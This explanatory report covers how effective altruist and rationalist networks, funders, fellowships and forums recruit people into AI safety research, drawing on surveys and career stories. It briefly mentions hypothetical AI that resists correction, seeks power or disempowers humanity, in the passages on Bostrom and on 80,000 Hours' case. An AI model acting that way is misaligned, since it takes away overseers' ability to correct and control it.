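# How effective altruist and rationalist networks recruit people into AI safety research, and what recruits already believe

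## The communities, the funders and the routes into the field

Many AI safety researchers entered the field through blogs, forums, career advisers, reading groups and mentored fellowships that effective altruists and rationalists built. The two groups overlap heavily but began with different interests. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to use evidence and argument to find how to do the most good with their money and careers. The rationalist community is a group of readers and writers centered on the website LessWrong and the essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on AI. Its stated subject is clear reasoning, but its members have also discussed AI risk from early on, because Yudkowsky was already worried about AI when he wrote the essays.

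Concern about existential risk joined the effective altruist and rationalist communities. In *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours counts a risk as existential if it could cause human extinction or "an equally permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity". An existential catastrophe could therefore leave people alive, for instance if highly intelligent AI systems permanently took control of the future.

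"AI safety" is harder to define. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) examines the simplest definition, that a research project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. The paper argues that this definition fits badly with how the field's own researchers and organisations talk. A study of bias in hiring software would qualify, for example. People in the recruiting network usually use the term more narrowly, for technical work meant to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced AI, though 80,000 Hours also includes policy and other non-technical work on the same danger. The choice of definition considerably changes how many people are counted as working in the field.

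### How the field came together

When Yudkowsky launched LessWrong in 2009, he had already spent years at the small research institute now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had been running the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford since 2005. Effective altruism developed in Oxford too. The Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord started a pledge to give to effective charities in 2009, and in 2011 MacAskill and Benjamin Todd founded 80,000 Hours, named for the number of hours in a working life.

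Early effective altruists talked mostly about global poverty. Some of them turned to AI because of an argument about how many people might live in the future. If future people matter, and there could be vastly many of them, then even a small reduction in the chance of extinction may do more good than any amount of poverty relief today. Someone who accepts this and thinks AI is a likely cause of extinction has a reason to change careers. A rationalist who doesn't want to die and finds the technical case for danger convincing can reach the same conclusion without considering future generations.

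Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the technical case to readers outside both communities. He argued that a machine far more capable than people, working towards a goal that its makers had badly specified, would have reasons to gather resources and resist correction. Large donations began within a year. Elon Musk gave $10 million in January 2015 for a round of research grants, and Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker funded by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, added about $1 million. Open Philanthropy then gave $5.6 million in 2016 towards a new centre at Berkeley under the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. 80,000 Hours has treated AI as the world's most pressing problem since 2016, according to its *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*. Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, remains the largest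 funder of AI safety work.

Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and a prominent effective altruist, opened a second large donor, the FTX Future Fund, in February 2022. By August it had given at least $18.7 million to AI safety recipients. FTX went bankrupt in November, the fund closed, and some recipients had to return money.

OpenAI released ChatGPT that same month. In 2023, hundreds of AI scientists and other public figures signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. A student entering the field today may well have heard about this risk in a newspaper or a lecture before meeting an effective altruist. That was much less likely in 2014, so what was true of early recruits may not hold for recent ones.

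*What were mistakes of AI Safety field-building?* (2025), a LessWrong post by a participant, credits the effective altruist and rationalist communities with the first significant efforts to build the field. According to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published by the news site Transformer, researchers who worried about existential risk built their own intellectual world outside the universities, and may have lost some of academia's strengths along with its drawbacks. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues at CITP, Princeton's centre for technology policy, treat the overlapping groups as a single "epistemic community", meaning one with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Its members now work throughout the technology industry, academia and policy organisations.

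### How many people work in it

80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* reports that the number of people working full time on reducing risks from advanced AI grew from a few dozen in 2017 to over a thousand by 2025, an increase it puts at 3,000%. It credits part of this growth to public interest in AI and much of it to "fieldbuilding", the insiders' word for recruiting people, training them and setting up the places where they work, which funders also call "capacity building". It cites a survey by Coefficient Giving in support. But 80,000 Hours does this recruiting itself and published the article to persuade readers to take up fieldbuilding, so it has an interest in crediting fieldbuilding for the growth.

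The field has clearly grown very fast since 2017, but the exact rate is less certain because the 2017 and 2025 figures may not count the same kinds of work. 80,000 Hours takes its 2017 figure of a "few dozen" from Benjamin Todd. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) reports a Todd figure for that year of about 30 researchers in technical safety groups. The 2025 total of about 1,100 includes roughly 600 people in technical work and 500 in policy, advocacy and similar work. If the "few dozen" are Todd's 30 researchers, the technical field grew about twentyfold, while comparing the 2017 figure with the 2025 total implies growth of more than thirtyfold.

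In *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, Hilton (2023) raised 80,000 Hours' estimate from 300 to 400 full-time equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval of 200 to 1,000. He estimated that about three quarters of the 400 did technical research. He put the number in complementary roles at another 800 or so, but called that figure highly uncertain.

There are good reasons to think 1,100 is too low. 80,000 Hours notes that the count covers only organisations that describe themselves as working on AI safety, and prefers an estimate of "a few thousand" for everyone working on major AI risks. It also reports that nearly 1,000 former students of BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses, now hold full-time AI safety roles. If the whole field had only 1,100 people, around nine in ten would be former BlueDot students, which is hard to believe. Either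 the field is considerably larger or BlueDot defines AI safety roles broadly.

For a newer count, MATS, a mentored research fellowship in AI safety, paid a contractor in spring 2026 to list every organisation in the field with its staff and spending. The contractor's *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026) describe the method but leave the totals to a formal report that MATS was expected to publish later in the year. The notes also explain why staff are hard to count. One man appeared in a senior position at four organisations, because early donors often end up leading or advising the groups they funded. Contractors, including the one doing the count, were not listed at any organisation. Non-Trivial, a scholarship programme that also supports young people working on climate and global health, devotes perhaps 10 to 25% of its effort to AI, so only a fraction of each employee should be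 counted.

The number of people in training is now large compared with any of these figures. 80,000 Hours reports an estimate by Kairos, which supports university groups, and Constellation, a nonprofit with a research workspace in Berkeley, that programmes will train about 2,000 AI safety research fellows in 2026 and only about 300 fellows for other kinds of work. The research fellows alone would outnumber the full-time workers of every kind found in the 2025 count. Even allowing for those who attend two programmes or leave, the field cannot be hiring most of them into posts that existed a year ago.

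### One student's route

Ines is an invented student in the second year of a computer science degree in Porto. A friend sends her a video about AI risk from AI in Context, a channel that 80,000 Hours runs. She follows it to the 80,000 Hours website and then to LessWrong, where people argue over the same claims at greater length. In the autumn she joins a university reading group whose organiser has had training from Kairos. The group meets weekly to discuss papers from a set list.

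By spring she wants to know whether she could do this for a living, so she applies for an advising call with 80,000 Hours. The adviser talks through her options, offers to introduce her to two researchers and suggests that she apply for fellowships. She gets into SPAR, a part-time programme that pairs students with mentors. MATS rejects her once and accepts her the following year, giving her a mentor, a stipend and a project for some months. She finishes with a paper, which she uses to apply for a job at a research nonprofit and, in case she doesn't get it, for a grant to continue alone.

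People call this sequence of steps the recruitment pipeline, and some people drop out at each stage. Suppose Ines reaches the end and agrees with the foundation that reads her grant application. She may have held its view before her friend sent the video, in which case she selected herself. MATS may have preferred applicants who held it, which is gatekeeping. The reading group may have changed her mind. Or she may have noticed what successful applications say and written hers to match. Researchers could not tell which of these happened from a survey taken on the day she applies.

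Many people do not follow this order. A doctoral student may work on robust machine learning because her supervisor does, and an engineer at an AI company may move to its safety team from another team. The contractor in *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* had mostly seen entrants who already knew the field existed: programmers and others from related work, people coming straight from their studies, and members of the rationalist community. Newer organisations such as Impact Academy look for experienced professionals who have not heard of the field. It has also become easier to start at the fellowship stage. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), a list on a personal website for people outside the usual academic and company channels, covers funded or free programmes with open applications. Most of these programmes require neither a doctorate nor machine learning publications.

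### What agreement with a funder consists of

People who say that AI safety researchers "agree with their funders" can mean that both groups think AI poses an existential risk, that both expect the danger at about the same time, that both favour the same strategy against it, or that both think the same research agendas deserve money.

People can accept some parts of the case for AI risk and reject others. 80,000 Hours builds that case from five claims: people will probably build advanced AI systems with long-term goals; such systems may be inclined to seek power; they could succeed in disempowering humanity; people might build them without adequate safeguards; and work on the problem is neglected and feasible. It calls the argument strong but not decisive. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI systems to remain tools under human control, reject the argument at an early step. Nora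 Belrose and Quintin Pope dispute that training would produce secret plans to seize power, yet still put the chance of a catastrophic takeover at roughly 1%. 80,000 Hours answers that nobody would ignore a one-in-a-hundred chance of a plane crash. A survey has to ask both how likely people think a catastrophe is and whether they think the problem deserves serious work, because someone can put the probability far lower than a funder does and still agree that the work matters.

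80,000 Hours now expects powerful AI systems sooner than it once did, so a recruit who adopted its earlier timeline and never revised it would now disagree with the organisation.

People who fully share the fear still disagree about strategy. Some may want better training methods, others government rules or a halt. 80,000 Hours lists a pause in building larger models among the policy options but says it is hard to know if or when that would be wise. Some people think the problem is virtually impossible to solve unless all AI development stops. A person can also think the risk is high and believe the field has done more harm than good so far. 80,000 Hours acknowledges critics who think it has done so by advertising how profitable AI could be or by tying safety to liberal politics.

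Agenda is the most specific of the four and the closest to a grant decision. Two researchers who both favour technical work can disagree over whether to fund interpretability (research into what happens inside a neural network) or control (methods for keeping a system from doing damage even if it has bad goals). Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* collects the projects on offer at MATS, SPAR and two similar programmes, and describes each as a bet by senior researchers more than an option for fellows to choose. A fellow who takes a project works on that bet whether or not she would have made it herself.

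The four do not build on one another. For example, someone who thinks talk of extinction is silly can still want interpretability funded purely out of scientific curiosity, and so agree with the funder only on the research agenda.

Whether agreement came before the money also depends on what counts as the first money. Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy, another grantmaker, support fellowships, advising services and student groups of the kind Ines passed through, according to 80,000 Hours. If a foundation funds the fellowship that pays Ines's stipend, she is already receiving the foundation's money, even though she has never written to it and may not know its name. The grant she later applies for in her own name would then be her first only in a formal sense. Some arrangements are closer still, such as the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which helps Coefficient Giving administer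 grants and also pays living stipends to some researchers, according to *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes*. If free courses and advising calls count too, a funder may have been spending money on Ines since the reading group, before she had formed any views for it to agree with.

Other first stipends come from an AI company instead of a foundation. Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own safety fellowship runs from September 2026 to February 2027, with a monthly stipend and mentors from its staff. For those fellows, the funder whose views matter is a company that builds AI systems. The fellowship still has a link to the networks, because fellows can work from Constellation's offices in Berkeley.

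## Which routes people in the field say brought them there

Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, made the most detailed counts of how people entered the field. It surveyed a few hundred people in 2020 and again in 2023 about what had led them to their work, partly to find out whether its grants were achieving anything. Respondents often credited university groups and 80,000 Hours in both surveys. But the funder found its respondents largely through people and organisations it already knew, and a large part of today's field has joined since the surveys.

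### The 2020 survey

Between September and November 2020, Open Philanthropy invited 242 people to fill in a questionnaire that took about three hours, and offered each of them $200. Most of the 217 who answered did or were considering "longtermist" work, chosen mainly for its effect on the far future. In practice this included AI risk, biosecurity and the growth of effective altruism itself, so some of the answers come from people who work on pandemics.

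The funder's staff found respondents for the survey by asking well-connected advisers in each field to recommend the people whose careers looked most valuable. As a rough standard, advisers were to recommend someone only if they would give up a one-time $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation to keep that person from being barred from the field. Some advisers worked at organisations that respondents later rated. Staff also looked for people who were familiar enough with effective altruist ideas, or close enough to someone in the community, that the survey wouldn't seem strange to them. A machine learning researcher who had come to AI safety through a supervisor and knew nobody in the network would probably not have been invited. The results can therefore help compare routes within the network, but they can't be used to estimate the share of AI safety researchers who came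 through it.

The questionnaire began with an open question asking respondents to name the four things since their teenage years that had most increased the good they expected to do, compared with people of similar ability and background. Open Philanthropy collected 867 entries, of which 45 to 50% clearly concerned effective altruism or related ideas. The others included a supportive family, an open mind, medical school and "my mom".

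Respondents then marked how much each of 34 organisations, writings and meeting places on a list drawn up by the staff had helped or hindered them. The staff gave 1 point for slight help, 3 for help and 10 for a lot of help, with the same numbers as negatives for hindrance. For some of the rankings, they also multiplied each person's points by a weight, which was their guess, made with advisers, at how much good that person's career would do. The weighted rankings therefore partly reflect which careers the funder already thought valuable. OpenAI, for example, scored far better with the weights than without them, because its employees tended to have high weights and to credit their employer.

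In *Introduction & Takeaways*, the opening post of the funder's report, Rose attributes 60 to 70% of the credit given to the 34 items in the staff's table to organisations, 20 to 30% to books, blogs and other writing, and 10 to 20% to local groups and discussion platforms. The split depends on what the staff included, and they had left out individual people. When Rose used responses to the open question to add conversations with particular people, the organisations' share fell to about 40%, with 30% going to individuals, 15% to writing and 10% to groups and platforms.

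Before the survey the staff had thought that a handful of projects might turn out over a hundred times as influential as the rest. In fact the best-scoring items got about 40 times the points of the worst, and none got more than 10% of the total. The items that did well on most of the measures were:

- 80,000 Hours
- the Centre for Effective Altruism, mostly because of its EA Global and EAGx conferences
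- local and university groups
- the Future of Humanity Institute
- the writings of Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Peter Singer, a philosopher whose arguments for giving to the distant poor helped inspire effective altruism.

LessWrong and the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs reasoning workshops, scored near the top on some measures and much lower on others.

University groups received 65 to 75% of the credit given to all groups, and the four at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard received 40 to 55%. This is weaker evidence for recruiting at a few famous universities than it appears, because the way the funder chose its respondents would have produced some of this result whatever the groups did. According to Open Philanthropy, 61% of respondents had studied at one of the world's top 15 universities, and Oxford was popular for graduate work probably in part because the Future of Humanity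 Institute was there. The four groups also received a fairly small share of the credit for all the listed items, at most about 11% if all groups and discussion platforms together received at most 20%.

Open Philanthropy also asked how respondents had first come across effective altruism or related ideas, such as rationalism and Bostrom's work on existential risk. The median age at first contact was 20 and the mean slightly over 21; 27% had been 18 or younger. A friend, relative or other personal contact played some part in 36% of cases, but no one person had introduced more than two respondents. Thirteen respondents had found two parts of the network separately, for instance LessWrong and the charity evaluator GiveWell, and learned only later that they were connected.

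The median respondent came across these ideas in 2015. Rose thinks most of the influences in the survey took effect between 2015 and 2018, when the field was still very small.

The answers also changed with the form of the question. Open Philanthropy came first or second when respondents saw its name in the table, but 13th or 15th when they had to supply names themselves. Local groups came first or tied for first on the open questions, but fourth or seventh on the table. About a fifth of a sample of 50 respondents contradicted themselves by naming an organisation, book or group among the four most important things in their lives, then preferring one they had left out when they chose from the table. Open Philanthropy advises readers to mostly ignore its own high ranking, since respondents may have credited it for funding other items in the table and knew that it could see who had written each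 answer.

### The 2023 survey

The funder ran a similar survey in 2023, and Bergal (2026) published the main results in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. She works on the Coefficient Giving team that funds field-building, and she wrote the post to persuade more people to do that work. The 329 respondents included staff at AI companies, employees of technical, policy and field-building organisations, and people early in their careers who seemed promising. As in 2020, they worked or were likely to work on global catastrophic risks, a wider category than AI. Each listed, unprompted, the four influences that had mattered most to their career. The table gives some of the answers.

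| Influence | People who named it (of 329) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| EA Global and EAGx conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| MacAskill's writing | 17 | 5% |
| Open Philanthropy | 14 | 4% |
| LessWrong | 12 | 4% |
| Bostrom's writing | 12 | 4% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |
| AGI Safety Fundamentals, an online course | 5 | 2% |

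Reading mattered a good deal more than any single row suggests, because the first row pools groups at many universities while each author has his own row. The six writers whom respondents named most often (Yudkowsky, MacAskill, Singer, Bostrom, Ord and the blogger Scott Alexander) received 101 mentions between them, against 82 for university groups. Some respondents probably named two of the six, so this doesn't show that more people credited writers than groups.

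Bergal warns that the answers mainly describe influences from 2020 to 2022. This matters most for the newest programmes, such as MATS, which was only getting started then. According to MATS, about 2,200 people applied for about 120 places in summer 2026, so the 2% in the table is a poor guide to how many people would name MATS now.

The two surveys can't show whether university groups became more important between 2020 and 2023. Open Philanthropy published the 2020 results mostly as shares of points or of entries, and Bergal published the 2023 results as shares of people. If every respondent named four influences and a quarter of respondents named a university group, those groups would be named by 25% of people but make up only about 6% of entries.

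Of the respondents, 60% credited part of their career to at least one programme or organisation that Bergal's team was funding. Bergal acknowledges that this figure may be skewed. Her team gathered respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through field-building organisations, which will tend to supply people they have helped. The question was open, so respondents were not prompted with names, as they had been by the table in 2020. But they knew which funder was asking, and Bergal thinks this may have primed them to think of projects it paid for.

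### What respondents mean by an influence

Bergal also asked several people whose work she thinks is valuable how they got into it and what mattered most. She hand-picked them, so their accounts can't be used to estimate how common any route is, but they make the table's entries easier to interpret.

Neel Nanda, a senior researcher at Google DeepMind, read Yudkowsky's novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* at 14 and found LessWrong and effective altruism through it. At 17 or 18 he went to ESPR, a rationality summer camp. He spent time with the effective altruism group at Cambridge but still expected to go into finance. A call with 80,000 Hours convinced him that he could try AI safety without first being sure he wanted to do it for life. He then did three internships in a year, but became almost certain to stay only after he took a job at Anthropic and found research that suited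 him. Nanda could have filled all four places on the funder's form with steps from this path, and without any one of them he might have gone into finance.

People's first contact with the field is not always what they think mattered most, so a survey's results can depend on which of the two it asks about. Someone handed Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the research organisation Apollo Research, a copy of *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015. When Bergal asked what had been most important, he left out the book and named the people he had looked up to, the personal grants that had made the move financially bearable, the donors who gave Apollo its first money, and MATS, without which he says Apollo would not exist.

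Max Nadeau, who now helps make technical AI safety grants at Coefficient Giving, already thought in high school that human-level AI would arrive in his lifetime and that it was important for this to go well. He didn't know that anyone was working on the problem until he met the AI safety community at Harvard. In a survey, his answer would look the same as that of a student whom the Harvard group had persuaded of both points.

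It is harder still to say what would have happened without an influence. Catherine Brewer, who works on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, guesses that the people she met at Oxford made her take AI safety seriously about six months sooner. Her colleague Julian Hazell says a career grant and a fellowship were very important to his path, but he thinks he would probably have reached AI governance anyway. Adam Kaufman, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, thinks he probably needed a community of people planning such careers before he could seriously consider one. All three could honestly list a group or programme among their top four influences, though the difference it made ranges from months to a whole career. The 2020 questionnaire asked whether some other event might have had a similar effect, but even careful respondents could only guess.

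Bergal takes the surveys and stories together as evidence that deliberate efforts make a big difference to careers. The surveys and stories support a weaker claim, that many people who now do this work took part in such efforts and value them. Estimating the size of the effect would also require information about similar people who never met a group or an adviser.

Judging these routes also requires knowing about the people who left. Rose says the 2020 data are mostly about success stories and contain very little about people who started towards this work and turned away. Suppose a hundred students try a university group. Five enter the field and credit the group, while ten others who had been curious about AI risk dislike the group and drop the subject. The survey would include only the five. Some routes may put people off more than others. With some exceptions, respondents reported negative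 feelings and harmful effects more often for rationalist organisations, writings and forums than for other influences, even though these respondents had stayed.

### Interviews and the wider EA Survey

Smaller and broader studies offer a partial check on the funder's surveys, but the two described here also draw heavily on the network. A writer at Nonlinear, a group that also turns EA Forum posts into podcasts, interviewed eleven people in AI safety about their careers. All of them knew effective altruism or rationalism, and most were active in at least one of the two communities. Three said that *Superintelligence* was particularly important in their decision to work on AI safety, and three said the same of 80,000 Hours' writing. All had studied science, mathematics or engineering, and many had attended an early-career programme at an organisation such as the Machine Intelligence Research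 Institute or the Future of Humanity Institute.

Nonlinear warns that the eleven interviewees are not a random sample and that survivorship bias matters, since people who tried and gave up were not interviewed. Some interviewees who now know about effective altruism also started outside the two communities. The field is so small that newcomers soon meet people who belong to them. Vael Gates was studying neuroscience at Berkeley when an interest in models of cognition led to Stuart Russell's centre, which introduced Gates to effective altruism, rationalism and AI safety. Ondrej Bajgar read an article about AI on the blog *Wait But Why*, taught himself machine learning and took a job at IBM. He grew worried at large AI conferences, where he felt that the field was moving fast and people were not paying attention to the long-term effects, and then joined the Future of Humanity Institute.

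The 2024 EA Survey covers far more people, but they come from all of effective altruism, including those who care mainly about global poverty or animals. The most common first contacts were a personal acquaintance (17.9%) and 80,000 Hours (15.8%). The researchers also coded 1,196 written answers and found that effective altruists had made some effort to reach the person in 55.2% of cases. That figure combines active outreach, such as advertisements and group events (31.2%), with cases in which someone came across a website or book that effective altruists had made (24%). In the remaining 44.8%, the person had, for example, heard about the movement from a friend or read about it in an ordinary news story.

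LessWrong was the first contact with effective altruism for 39.1% of respondents to the 2014 EA Survey and for fewer than 10% by 2024. The drop doesn't show that the site has become less important for AI safety, because a programmer who finds LessWrong, starts to worry about AI and never thinks of himself as an effective altruist has little reason to fill in an EA survey. The survey therefore can't measure how many people now reach AI safety without going through effective altruism.

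### Whether newcomers still arrive through effective altruism

Bergal writes that before 2023, many more of the people doing valuable work in AI safety got involved through effective altruism, and that it is now more common to encounter AI safety first. Neither of the funder's surveys can confirm this change, because both cover earlier years. Her view is an impression from seeing many grant applicants, most of whom presumably want money from a funder with roots in effective altruism. If anything, that should make her underestimate how many people arrive by other routes.

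The change is plausible. The recent popular works that Bergal lists, such as *AI 2027* and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, are about AI and aim at a broad public, whereas Singer and MacAskill brought readers in with arguments about how to do good, and some of those readers later moved on to AI. Universities have changed too. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, told Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, that safety research is now a "super, super hot topic" in traditional computer science departments. Students there can study it with a supervisor and classmates who have no connection to either community.

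The number of applicants has also grown so fast that the 2023 answers cannot describe most applicants. *Ryan Kidd's Quick takes* (Kidd, 2025) puts the growth in applications to MATS, which Kidd directs, at 70% a year, and relays a figure of 4.7 times a year for BlueDot Impact. Transformer reports a much steeper rise for MATS, roughly twentyfold in three years, compared with about fivefold at 70% a year. On either figure, most people who have ever applied to MATS did so after the period the 2023 survey mainly covers. Growth alone doesn't show where the applicants came from, since effective altruist groups and advisers could have sent many of them.

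A survey that asked recent entrants how they first heard of AI risk could settle the matter. MATS surveyed 123 of its former fellows in the third quarter of 2025, most of them from recent cohorts, but the published results cover how MATS helped them, not how they first heard of AI risk. The fellows most often credited MATS with better research or technical skills (32 people), a stronger CV (30) and professional connections (24).

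Even if Bergal is right, newcomers may depend more on the old network than the word "directly" suggests. A student like Ines, who watched a video and then joined a reading group, learned about AI safety before effective altruism and may never call herself an effective altruist. Yet the old network helped make or pay for both the video and the group. To find out how far recruitment has moved away from that network, researchers would need to ask people hired since 2023, including those with no ties to it, where they first heard about AI risk, whether they already knew of effective altruism, and who produced or paid for what they heard.

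## Online writing and forums

Some people first come to AI safety by reading on their own. They find a novel, a book or a blog post, follow its links to older essays, and after months or years start commenting and then posting on a forum. A researcher who likes their posts may offer to mentor them or suggest a job. Because the early steps are free and need nobody's permission, people far from any university group can take this route, but nobody knows how many readers give up.

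### From a chance find to a first post

LessWrong directs newcomers to three "core readings". *Rationality: From AI to Zombies* collects the essays, known as the Sequences, that Yudkowsky began posting almost daily in 2006. *The Codex* gathers essays by Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex and now writes its successor, Astral Codex Ten. The third is Yudkowsky's *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a fan fiction in which an Oxford scientist helps raise Harry, who brings the experimental method to the wizarding world. Very little of it concerns AI, which makes it an unusual recruiting text for AI safety.

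Eliezer Yudkowsky's novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* still brings people to LessWrong, although he finished it in 2015. In the volunteer-run survey of LessWrong readers for 2024, 57 of the 260 people who answered the question had found the site through the novel, 45 through Scott Alexander's blog and 13 through an effective altruist website. Among the 42 who had joined within the past year, nine had come through the blog and eight through the novel.

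These figures come from only 279 keen readers, half as many as took the survey the year before. LessWrong's email of selected posts, by comparison, had over 30,000 subscribers in January 2025. Alexander's readers are easier to reach because he emails his survey to every subscriber, and Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Survey Results 2025* reports 5,975 respondents.

Most readers never become active enough online for an employer to notice them. A third of those who answered the LessWrong survey had never posted or commented, and another quarter had only commented. The share who never post or comment must be much larger among all readers. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Bergal guesses that many people follow the subject online in an abstract, detached way until a programme or event, especially one held in person, makes them seriously consider changing careers.

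*Lessons from my time in effective altruism* describes a path that fits her guess. The writer learned of effective altruism from LessWrong posts and, a few years later, around the end of 2014, arrived at Oxford to study computer science and philosophy. The writer then went to conferences and befriended student organisers, and later turned to AI safety, starting with a master's degree in machine learning. The writer had already taken much of this outlook from the posts before meeting an organiser.

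### How the three forums differ

LessWrong is the most general of the three main forums. Anyone can open an account and write about almost anything, though the moderators reserve the front page for posts that are not tied to the news and are written more to explain than to persuade. The EA Forum covers all of effective altruism, so posts on AI safety compete there with posts on charity evaluation and animal welfare. Users can post, comment and vote without any karma, the score they earn from other people's votes, but a few features require it, such as adding a co-author, which takes 100 points.

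The LessWrong team launched the AI Alignment Forum in 2018 for researchers trying to make very powerful AI systems act in line with human values. Anyone can read it, but in 2021 only 50 to 100 members could post there without review. Doing alignment research professionally, even very well, does not guarantee membership; normally, several existing members must first be excited about the person's work. Members can also promote other people's LessWrong posts to the Alignment Forum. According to the forum's *Welcome and FAQ*, everything posted there is automatically copied to LessWrong, so newcomers can read and answer the leading researchers without joining the Alignment Forum.

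Joining the Alignment Forum used to depend more on whom an applicant knew. In *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*, a doctoral student working on interpretability recalls applying twice in 2020 and never hearing back. A colleague who was already a member asked a moderator they knew about the student's application. The moderator suggested posting to LessWrong and waiting for promotion, but the two used the colleague's account instead. A forum administrator replied in the same discussion that the administrators accept almost no applications and prefer to choose people themselves, in rounds of invitations.

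In *How does one get invited to the alignment forum*, one moderator lists the expected ways to join the AI Alignment Forum: write LessWrong comments that members promote, do alignment work that the moderator recognises and thinks is good, or attend certain events. A stranger can do the first, but the others favour people the network already knows. Since August 2021, non-members have also been able to submit work directly. The forum promises a decision within three days, with at least one sentence of explanation for a rejection. The submission appears on LessWrong either way.

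### How karma ranks a post

LessWrong asks users to vote a post up if they want to see more like it and down if they want less. The front page ranks posts by a formula taken from the technology site Hacker News, which moves a post up as it gains karma and down as it ages.

A user's votes count for more as their karma, the total their posts and comments have earned, increases. On LessWrong, an ordinary vote is worth one point from a user with no karma and two from a user with 1,000, according to LessWrong's *Vote strength*. The differences are larger for "strong" votes, which users can also cast. *Eliminate or adjust strong upvotes to improve the forum* gives part of the EA Forum's scale for strong votes: one point for a new user, two at 10 karma, three at 100 and four at 250. One commenter there had a strong vote worth eight.

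If two new users each give a post an ordinary upvote and one user with 250 karma gives it a strong downvote, the post's score is minus two, not counting any points it started with, even though two of its three voters liked it. A few early votes like these can decide whether a newcomer's post gets any readers.

The total also doesn't show how divided the voters were. As *Forum karma overrates some posts* points out, if every vote has equal weight, a post with 50 upvotes and 30 downvotes gets the same score as one with 20 upvotes and no downvotes. A divisive post with a large audience can therefore rank as high as a technical post that nearly everyone in a small audience liked.

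### A post in place of a paper

In most sciences, young researchers show their ability by publishing peer-reviewed work in journals or at conferences. The founders of the AI Alignment Forum thought a good forum would now serve the field better than journals. Authors could publish at once, and readers' ratings would provide the "peer review".

Such a post is valuable on a job application because of who reads it. The forum drew its members from DeepMind, OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Open Philanthropy and similar places, and from their collaborators. A newcomer needs no degree or supervisor to write a post, and when a member promotes it, people who hire, mentor and award grants may see it within days. They can read the argument, the objections and how the writer handled them.

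Nobody has to read a forum post, so a dull one on an obscure question may go unreviewed. Journals mostly avoid this problem because editors have to find reviewers even for papers like that. High karma may mean that experts checked every step of the argument, or that many people liked the introduction. Karma also has little value outside the network, so someone who may want a university post still needs papers.

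Of the 268 people who answered a question about jobs in the 2024 LessWrong survey, 34 had found a job or an employee through the community, and 17 more weren't sure. The answers don't distinguish finding a job from hiring someone, or connections made through forum posts from friendships made at meetups. Good writing can also lead to a job when shared privately. Ryan Kidd sent one of the organisers of MATS a document on how he would improve the programme, was invited to join the team, and now directs it.

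### Neel Nanda's path

Nanda, the interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, started with the Harry Potter novel and went through most of the stages of this route. He now advises others to "write publicly" and to contact researchers they admire, according to 80,000 Hours' *Neel Nanda on leading a Google DeepMind team at 26* (2025), but when he describes how he entered the field, he doesn't mention any post that attracted an employer's attention. The table shows how each step affected his views and, separately, his career prospects.

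| Step | Effect on his views | Effect on his prospects |
|---|---|---|
| The novel, then LessWrong, from age 14 | Made him curious about these communities and their ideas | None yet |
| ESPR, a summer camp, at 17 or 18 | New ideas about ambition and clear thinking | First ties in person |
| Effective altruism group at Cambridge | A sense that he should perhaps act on this in his career | Friends in the community |
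| Call with 80,000 Hours | He no longer thought he had to be certain before trying | Introductions to working researchers |
| Three internships | More convinced that the danger was pressing | Skills and realistic job options |
| Job at Anthropic | Found that interpretability suited him | A salary and a mentor, Chris Olah |

Nanda came across AI risk through reading, but that didn't lead him to plan a career in the field. As an undergraduate he still found AI safety "kind of weird and vague". The camp, the group and the call mainly changed his idea of what he could do and how sure he had to be before doing it. His view of the danger seems to have shifted most during the internships, when he was already working in the field.

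He thinks little of what the internships produced. He calls one, in theory at the Future of Humanity Institute, useless for impact, and another suffered from remote work across an eight-hour time difference. They mattered because he met people doing the research and saw that he could be one of them. 80,000 Hours adds that he was sceptical of longtermism throughout this time and came to think the risk from AI pressing enough to justify the work for the sake of people alive today. Many effective altruists had instead come to worry about AI through the argument about future generations.

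The same profile makes the advising call look more decisive than Nanda does. In the profile, he is near the end of his degree and undecided between finance and a master's when he speaks to the advisers, and he then chooses a year of internships. Nanda says the call took place in his second year. Later, the pandemic made a master's unappealing, and he nearly accepted a full-time offer from the trading firm Jane Street before deciding he was being too cautious. He has spoken to the advisers three times, so the two accounts may describe different conversations, but the organisation also has little reason to emphasise the pandemic's role when presenting his career as its own success.

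Nanda attributes his success mostly to luck. He writes on his website that he now considers himself a member of both communities, and he takes on new researchers through MATS. 80,000 Hours reports that by September 2025 he had mentored about 50 people, seven of whom were working at leading AI companies.

### Whom the reading selects

Nobody assigns the reading on a forum, so someone who tries three of Yudkowsky's essays and finds them silly closes the page and leaves no vote, comment or survey answer. In contrast, a lecturer who assigns *Superintelligence* learns what unconvinced students thought, because they have to write essays too. The readers who remain on a forum have repeatedly chosen to continue. In the 2024 survey, 41% of respondents had read all or nearly all of the Sequences, which run to hundreds of thousands of words.

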